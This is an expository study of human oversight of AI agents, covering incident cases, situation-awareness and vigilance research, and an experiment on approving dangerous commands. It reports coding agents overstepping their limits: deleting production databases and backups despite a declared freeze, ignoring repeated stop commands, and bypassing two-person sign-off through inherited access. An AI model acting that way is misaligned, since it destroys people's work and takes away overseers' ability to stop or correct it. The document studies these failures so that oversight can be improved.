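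The two columns also partly compare old systems with new ones, because the incidents run from 2016 to 2026 and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent. The finding that every mode occurs at both levels is less surprising because the researchers derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. The "high" level includes both users who approved a plan beforehand and users who read a summary afterwards.

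Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation deploys an agent as well as on the model. They also say that the same model can fail differently on the same task in different set-ups. The incidents make this plausible, but they differ in model, task and setting. A proper test would hold the model and task fixed and vary the set-up, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

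### From wrong outputs to completed actions

Greater autonomy mainly changes the form that failures take. At low autonomy, the agent usually produces something wrong, and a person reads it or passes it on. When a student asked Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She could see the result and decline to use it. An agent's purchase of eggs without a journalist's approval was also a boundary violation, but the journalist found out only after the order was placed.

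Undetected errors also spread further. Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report that contained invented references, and an outside academic caught them after publication. An app-building agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 released applications had the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

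Failures become harder to repair with more autonomy, because correcting a false statement is no longer enough. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and removing the claims worked for only three days. That was a serious failure, but a lasting correction was possible. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

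The time to intervene also shrinks. Of the twelve modes, "no timely intervention" is the most concentrated at high autonomy, where 54 of its 60 cases occurred. It appears in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of low-autonomy ones. At low autonomy, outputs were typically delivered as soon as they were produced, as when Apple's notification summaries announced the winner of a darts final that had not yet taken place. An agent's work consists of many steps, so a person could in principle step in between them, but the time to do so can be very short. A coding agent working on a routine task for PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds, roughly the time the billing agent took over a single action. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request, with no approval step in between.

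Some of the people harmed had never used the agent involved and had no control over it. One agent, while exploring a gym's booking system for its user, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place. Another agent published a post accusing a volunteer who maintained a software project of discrimination after he rejected its code contribution.

Systems with low autonomy can still cause harm. A 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died while travelling to meet a persona of a chatbot that only talked, after it had told him it was real. Almost all the dependency cases involve conversational systems like this one. The five at high autonomy include a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months. On his fatal trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings.

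### Three safeguards that failed

Organisations usually rely on instructions, stop commands and sign-off rules to limit an agent. Each failed in one of the best-known incidents.

In July 2025 a company founder who was building software with Replit's coding agent declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted the company's production database. It then reported that it had acted without permission, and the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The freeze was meant to hold the agent to level 4 of the ten, where it could recommend actions but not take them. In effect the agent stayed at level 7, because the freeze was only an instruction, given through the same channel as all the others. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent weighs such a prohibition against its other instructions, whereas a real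 boundary, such as a limit on its permissions, would be one it could not cross.

The OpenClaw case is a bigger problem for the idea of human oversight, because the overseer did what was expected of her. An alignment director at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent start to delete her Gmail inbox in bulk. She understood the failure, had the authority to stop it, and repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Even the observer, the least involved of Feng and colleagues' five roles, is supposed to have a working off switch, but she had one only at her computer. In several of the incidents, people regained control only by going outside the interface they used to give instructions.

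Amazon had a stronger safeguard than either of these. Changes to its production systems normally required sign-off by two people, a rule that did not depend on the wording of a prompt. In December 2025 an engineer at its cloud division, AWS, had the Kiro coding agent fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the sign-off. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours for customers who had never dealt with the agent.

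The rule was meant to have a second person review risky decisions, but in this case no person had made the decision. Applying any of the three scales beforehand would not have revealed this problem, because they describe how an agent and its user share the work, not whose authority the agent carries. This was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

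## Situation awareness and taking over from automation

When Replit's agent deleted the founder's database, he had the authority to stop it but didn't know what it was doing until it had finished. Researchers call the knowledge he lacked situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley, whose definition most of the field uses, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next.

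At the first level, an air traffic controller sees that two aircraft are at 37,000 feet. At the second, the controller understands that their paths converge, and at the third, predicts that they will pass too close. In the billing session, the developer would have had to notice the agent's edit to the rounding rule, understand that it changes what customers get back, and foresee that the accounts won't balance at the end of the month. Each level mostly depends on the one before it, so a developer who never sees the edit can't reach the other two.

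### How automation weakens awareness

Automation affects perception first. Drivers have to watch the road while they steer, but once a machine steers, they no longer have to and they look less often, especially if the machine has been reliable or they have something else to do.

People can understand a situation less well even if they keep monitoring it. To choose an action, people have to weigh facts against each other, and they remember better what they have worked out for themselves (the generation effect). Someone who only watches a machine's choices does less of this weighing and so processes the information more passively.

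Operators learn to predict what a system will do partly from the feedback they get when they act on it. An operator who opens a valve and watches the pressure rise learns how quickly the plant responds. If a computer opens the valve, the operator learns less from watching, or nothing if the display doesn't show the valve.

The result is the "out-of-the-loop problem." When automation fails, people who were supervising it do the task more slowly or less well than people who were doing it all along. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, helped participants to varying degrees and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants had still perceived the relevant facts but understood them less well, so Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely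 cause was that participants had processed the information passively. The loss was smaller when people kept more control over the decisions. If these results carry over to coding agents, a developer could read every line of an agent's log and still understand the work poorly.

Endsley later described an "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. Greater reliability can still make the system safer overall. Suppose a system fails ten times a year and its overseer catches eight of the failures, so two get through. A better version fails once a year, and the overseer, now out of practice, misses that failure. The better version is still safer, provided that its failures are no more severe. But the overseer no longer contributes to that safety, and an organisation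 that still counts on a person to catch the remaining failure is mistaken.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reached a similar conclusion by a longer route that takes in skill as well as awareness. Her main concern was process plants, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. Operators get whatever is left, including the situations that nobody could work out how to automate.
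2. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After enough time spent watching a computer do the job, the experienced operator may be a novice again.
3. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. People build it by trying things and seeing the results, and they retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often.
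4. Good decisions also require a picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to form. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.
5. Watching carefully can't make up for this. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.
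6. When a person does have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload than usual.

Automation therefore gives the operator a task that only someone already in control can do. Alarms help with the fifth problem, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve it either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

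Bainbridge also argued that monitoring can be "an impossible task", however attentive the operator is. If a company uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can't check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and may have no good basis for that.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and some of its premises have stronger support than others. The second rests on studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators, and the fifth on laboratory studies of vigilance. The long-term form of the third was a worry about future operators. Operators in 1983 had mostly learned by running plants manually, and Bainbridge feared that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations couldn't be expected to have. Many developers who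 now supervise coding agents likewise learned by writing code themselves. The vigilance premise fits these developers less well because it concerns watching a control panel where little happens, while an agent that acts every nine seconds produces far too much to watch.

Her remedies depended on how quickly a failure develops. If the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, a manual shutdown is feasible. If there is less time, operators can gain some by using responses they have practised heavily on a realistic simulator. Failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant shouldn't be built. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups in about nine seconds belongs in the last group, so no improvement in its overseer's awareness would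 have been a dependable safeguard.

### Experiments with failing automation

In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then by their results. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two orders agreed. It runs from +1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.

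| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The effect on workload narrowly missed statistical significance. More automation reduced situation awareness in five experiments, had no detected effect on it in four and increased it in two.

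Onnasch and colleagues thought the greatest danger came when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. The idea still fits with the generation effect, since a person who no longer chooses actions loses the main reason to think the situation through.

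*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested the same boundary in a later, larger experiment, in which 204 university students managed simulated air traffic. They had to spot conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would come within five nautical miles of each other at the same altitude, and send one aircraft in each pair higher. Half the students had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair on converging paths at the same altitude and left them to judge whether the two would conflict. The other half had a higher degree of automation, which resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

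Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts. The automation handled 24 of them (80%) correctly. It missed the same six in both conditions, failing either to highlight the pair or to resolve the conflict, and the students then had to find and fix the conflict themselves.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts the automation had missed, but the proportion resolved didn't differ significantly between the groups. A 12-second delay could matter a great deal in a busy sector but would hardly matter to someone reviewing a document. Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness, so their result is consistent with the out-of-the-loop explanation but doesn't test it.

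The students also reported every three minutes how they felt. For each point that a student's workload rating rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next missed conflict. For fatigue, the figure was 1.4. This supports Bainbridge's point that takeover demands spare capacity. However, an earlier study by the same group found no effect of workload, and several of that study's other findings didn't replicate here.

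The experiment may also understate the delay in real systems, because its automation missed one conflict in five, often enough to keep reminding people to stay alert. Companies seldom deploy automation that unreliable in safety-critical work, and people generally detect failures less well when they are rare.

### Whether experts show the same trade-off

Most of this evidence comes from students who learned a task in an afternoon. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Results from the four were mixed. Air traffic controllers showed no effect of automation on any measure. Airline pilots showed a clear benefit in routine work, but that study gave no figure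 for performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts grew out of a long series of simulator studies of nuclear plant control, which they traced back to 1997 in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one study with licensed operators, they compared four levels of automation for operating procedures. The level made no difference to routine performance or workload, and situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested for the trade-off directly and didn't find it. The participants were again expert operators doing realistic tasks, in a full-scope simulator that reproduces a whole control room.

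Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had found no effect of the degree of automation but hadn't properly tested the trade-off. This objection seems reasonable. The lumberjack effect predicts that automation which helps more in routine work will harm performance more when it fails. If a higher degree of automation doesn't help with routine work, as in the earlier results from licensed operators, there is no benefit to trade against worse performance after a failure. Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that the difference is zero, particularly when licensed operators are scarce and samples are small.

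But if, as this defence holds, the effect appears only where automation clearly improves routine work, designers can't assume it will appear whenever they automate more. Onnasch's side has also accepted that the shortage of real operators was a weakness of the meta-analysis, and explained that few studies of real operators existed at the time. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that the predictions may hold in simple work environments.

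The safest reading is that novices doing simple tasks are often worse at taking over when the degree of automation is higher, and that nobody has established the same for trained crews in complex plants. It isn't obvious which group developers using coding agents resemble. Many are software experts, but few have had training comparable to the simulator sessions that prepare nuclear operators for automation failures.

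### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

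| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Was travelling at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detected the woman by radar, about 350 feet ahead, and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 seconds | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
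| 2.6 seconds | Classed her as a bicycle, first as stationary and then as travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised an emergency and held back its braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Was still holding back | Looked up at the road |
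| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Was travelling at 39 mph | Began to steer left |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car tracked the woman throughout but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. The software also wasn't designed to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

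Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Afterward, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The design therefore relied most on the operator in the emergencies that left her the least time, and the car didn't alert her when the pause began.

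An attentive operator would probably still have had enough time to prevent the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian within a driver's normal view. The NTSB estimated that someone watching the road would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin a response that prevented the crash, whereas this operator had about one second. The operator had been streaming a television show throughout the trip and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

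The crash is relevant to situation awareness even if the operator's behavior was misconduct. The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but they also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning insufficient attention to a system because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Nobody steering by hand could watch television for a third of a trip, at least not for long, but in a car that drives itself, the habit can continue for months without consequences. Uber's cameras would have revealed it, but the company rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second operator in each car.

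An earlier event in the report shows how much an alert can matter. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulations, the car's built-in collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. Uber had switched both off during autonomous driving, mainly because Volvo's radar and its own could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber restored them, returned to using two operators and installed a camera that detects when the operator looks away.

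### Moving processes and finished work

The Tempe operator had to take over a moving vehicle. Someone who takes over from an AI agent may also have to step in while it is still acting, or may have to reconstruct work it has already finished, which requires a different kind of awareness.

A moving process changes while the person is trying to understand it, so anticipation matters most, and a correct judgment may come too late to be useful. Awareness alone isn't enough to take over such a process, as the Meta employee found when her agent carried on despite her stop commands.

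Finished work holds still. The developer in the billing session could have read the changed files the next morning at any pace. The difficulty is in understanding: the developer has to work out why the agent changed the rounding rule and what else depends on it, without having made any of the decisions that led there. There is also no approaching car to make the need obvious. A driver learns within seconds that a takeover has failed, whereas a rounding error might go unnoticed until an accountant finds it. (Why reviewers miss such errors even when they look is the subject of the next section.)

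Many cases combine the two. If the developer stops the agent at action 400, half the billing code uses the new payment provider and half uses the old one. The files have stopped changing, but customers may still be asking for refunds. The developer has to work out what the agent did before deciding whether to finish the job, undo it or let the agent continue.

Undoing the work is often the best choice, and it requires much less awareness than the other options. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap, because the operator doesn't have to understand the failure first. Software teams usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can restore one without knowing what went wrong. Operators can't return to an earlier state when an aircraft is in flight, or when the agent has deleted a live database's backups.

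These differences limit what we can learn about agents from the older experiments. A 12-second delay in air traffic control can't be used to estimate how many minutes a developer needs to read code. The mechanism may carry over better than the measurements, because a developer who lets an agent choose the actions gives up the same active thinking that participants gave up in the navigation and air traffic tasks.

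There is still little direct evidence on agents. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Valerie Chen and colleagues compared GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as people work, with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs commands itself. The participants already used Copilot regularly. The agent reduced the effort that tasks took and could complete some that the developers might not have managed alone. But Chen and colleagues also found that it was hard to give users an adequate understanding of what the agent did. This resembles the first half of the lumberjack effect, in which automation improves routine performance but weakens awareness. To test the second half, researchers would need to make an agent fail on a few known tasks out of many, as Griffiths and colleagues did with their automation, and measure how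 long developers take to find and repair the damage.

Military researchers have found the same gap. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them that agents weaken. Some of these concern whether people can supervise the system. Agents are opaque, adapt as they work and delegate tasks to other agents, so operators understand the system less well and have less time to intervene. An agent that keeps memories between sessions may also behave differently a week after its operator learned to supervise it. Richard and colleagues therefore warn against inferring human oversight from an operator's presence. They didn't assess how to test supervision itself, because that would take experiments with human participants and a stable baseline for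 the agent's behaviour. Such a baseline is hard to obtain for a system that keeps changing.

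## Why reviewers miss an agent's errors

A reviewer with plenty of time, full authority and the right file open can still approve an agent's mistake. Suppose the developer in the billing session comes back the next morning and reads all 170 edits, and the change to how refunds round is number 112. Psychologists have studied at least four reasons why the developer might pass over it:

- **Declining vigilance.** Attention fades with time on a monotonous task, so edit 112 gets less of it than edit 5 did.
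- **Rarity.** The first 111 edits were fine, so the developer no longer expects a bad one and searches less thoroughly.
- **Complacency.** The agent has worked well for months and other jobs are waiting, so the developer checks less than the risk calls for.
- **Automation bias.** The tests pass and the agent's summary doesn't mention refunds, and the developer accepts this instead of looking for evidence.

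Several of these causes usually operate at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, a rest break may restore vigilance, but it won't correct a misleading summary.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer can catch an error (a hit), approve it (a miss), or refuse sound work (a false alarm). The hit rate is the share of errors caught, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items refused. A hit rate means little by itself, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every error.

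Signal detection theory uses the two rates to separate sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell errors from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of trouble the reviewer needs before refusing. As the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* explains, people can miss a signal because they can't distinguish it or because they are reluctant to report it. The usual measure of sensitivity is

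d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer is guessing. Three invented reviewers show why the false alarms matter:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Equally sensitive, but slower to refuse | 50% | 2% | 2 |
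| Less sensitive | 50% | 16% | 1 |

The second and third reviewers each miss half the errors. The second can still tell good work from bad and could catch more errors by rejecting work more readily, while the third would have to reject much more sound work to do the same.

Some reviewers also miss errors because they stop looking. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, point out that a person who looks away or daydreams for part of a watch has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish statistically from lower sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion. This seriously complicates approval steps, where a person can press "yes" without reading anything.

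### Declining vigilance

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

In Norman Mackworth's "Clock Test", published in 1948, observers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. They had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Detection fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch. According to the National Academies, later studies typically found that the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

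A half-hour break restored performance. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports that a telephone call after an hour, encouraging the observers to try harder, also improved it sharply. Warning them beforehand to be on high alert during a supposedly dangerous period had no effect. The interruption seems to have worked better than an instruction to pay attention, so a company policy of telling reviewers to be careful may not help much.

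Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what declines. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed a reconciliation, summarised in the notes in *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*. He found that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with something they held in memory. In other conditions, observers only became more cautious about reporting. More recent work favours caution and lapses of attention as explanations. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, note that one study found that lost sensitivity, greater caution and lapses all contributed, but that follow-ups using the same method found only caution and lapses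 to be reliable predictors of the decline.

An agent's log is busier than the control panels Bainbridge had in mind, but Mackworth's observers also had something to look at every second, almost all of it unimportant. Reviewing code also requires the kind of memory Parasuraman identified, because the developer has to compare each edit with requirements that aren't on the screen. Reviewers' vigilance probably declines too, though the size and timing of the decline could be quite different from those in the clock experiment.

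### Rarity

Rarity also makes people miss things, even when they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from about 7% to about 30%.

The effect can be larger for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people playing an airport-screening game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The lower detection rate is more worrying for the oversight of agents, because a dangerous action may well be that rare.

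Experts can also miss targets that are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The session also differed from normal work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

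People miss more targets when targets are rare, and most of this effect seems to come from a shift in their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, hits and false alarms both fall and people answer "nothing there" more quickly. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image. Some misses may just be habit, since a person who has pressed the same key 200 times can press it again before noticing the target. A reviewer who repeatedly clicks "approve" can make the same mistake.

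This behaviour is sensible if a miss does about as much harm as a false alarm, but not if a miss lets the agent delete a database and a false alarm only delays it by a minute. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as hard to reduce. The effect adds to the automation conundrum that Endsley described, since errors become rarer as agents improve.

### Complacency

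Participants in the rarity experiments had one task, but complacency, as aviation researchers use the term, mostly appears when people have several tasks and a machine handles one of them. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants in a simple flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a fault.

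The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low for others. Participants whose automation was constant caught only about a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied caught roughly four-fifths. The problem disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. Participants could evidently see the failures, but constant automation led them to turn their attention elsewhere.

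Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) then tested whether people would notice a single failure in a 30-minute session, which is closer to overseeing a good agent. According to the summary in *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, people who monitored the automation alongside other tasks detected the failure less often than people running the system manually. Those with other tasks caught it more often in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, while people who only had to monitor the automation did equally well in both periods.

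A reviewer who misses an error wasn't necessarily complacent. Checking a reliable system only occasionally can be a good use of time, and even a well-chosen schedule of checks will miss some failures. Reviewers are complacent only if they check less than the likelihood and severity of failure justify. A developer who turns to other work while an agent runs has created much the same conditions as the 1993 experiment, but whether the developer is complacent depends on what damage the agent could do.

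### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated mission and respond to events on a set of gauges. Half the students also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew that the aid might not be. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it missed the event about 40% of the time, while those with only the gauges missed almost none. When the aid recommended something that the gauges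 contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

The students with the aid had the same information as the others, but they did worse because they also had a convenient substitute for reading it. In the billing session, the closing summary could have the same effect. The developer makes an error of omission if the summary leaves out the refund change and they therefore don't look. Approving the agent's request to "clear temporary files", although the command plainly names a folder of customer records, would be an error of commission.

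### A dangerous command among routine requests

An approval step is supposed to let people catch an agent's errors before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test so far of whether people use it that way. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, could traditionally accept or refuse each command that needed permission.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. A classifier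 that automatically checks each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The decline from 17% to 5% looks like a loss of vigilance, but it could equally come from growing confidence that the requests are harmless. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Fatigue can't be the main explanation, because testers who had just started were already approving five out of six dangerous commands.

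The testers also added very little to the automatic check, which blocked 800 commands that they approved. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of those 116. The shortfall suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise.

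Figures from ordinary use show the same pattern. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code but reject 39% of the agent's plans. At some point, 62% of users have turned permission checks off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The 97% approval rate for commands isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, because if 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The 39% figure for plans is also ambiguous. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or solves the wrong problem, and plans probably need changes more often than single commands do. Still, plans come up less often, are written in ordinary language and give the user a real choice. The difference at least shows that people who approve nearly every command can still reject a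 plan.

By a rough calculation, stricter testers could have matched the automatic check's 89% only by also refusing about two-thirds of the harmless commands. This assumes that they originally refused harmless commands as often as ordinary users refuse requests (3%), which would put their sensitivity (d′) at about 0.8. The 3% comes from a different group of people, who often refuse commands for reasons other than danger. The calculation also assumes that the testers were reading the requests. If most weren't, getting them to read would help more than getting them to be stricter.

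### How far to trust the experiment

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted database would not have affected their own work. People may take more care with their own projects. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. It is hard to say whether these effects make the 13.6% figure too low or too high overall, but it would have to be far too low for human review to be a dependable safeguard.

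Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer this result, since its agent gets more done when it doesn't stop to ask. Its article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the automatic check, so readers can't use it to compare their sensitivity. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate results on prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

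Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. This partly addresses the concern about artificial conditions. But users chose their own settings, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

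Human review does sometimes work: in a 2026 case that the UK AI Security Institute reported, a human reviewer caught an agent's harmful change.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent asks permission for 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The numbers below are illustrative, because they are based on the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, which might not hold in ordinary work.

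| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Person, average | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Person, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Automatic check | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

At five seconds per request, the reviewer would spend almost 14 hours on the 10,000 requests and stop one or two dangerous actions. If they also refused 3% of the harmless actions, they would make about 300 unnecessary refusals, which would be nearly all the refusals they made. Someone who approved all 10,000 requests without reading them would be right 99.9% of the time and would get almost no feedback that anything was wrong with doing so.

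False alarms matter for the automatic check too. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would block about 100 harmless actions along with the 9 dangerous ones. With a rate of 10%, it would block about 1,000, and users would probably start looking for the off switch. (A later section takes up how such checks fit into oversight as a whole.)

The example also covers only recognisably dangerous actions. The edit to the rounding rule was an ordinary change to a file the agent was supposed to change, so a classifier that looks for destructive commands would have had no basis for stopping it.

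### Checking without finding the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied silent errors like these. Thirty-six people who knew Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with an error that the supplied tests caught, and one with a silent error that they missed. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on examples of their own and question the agent.

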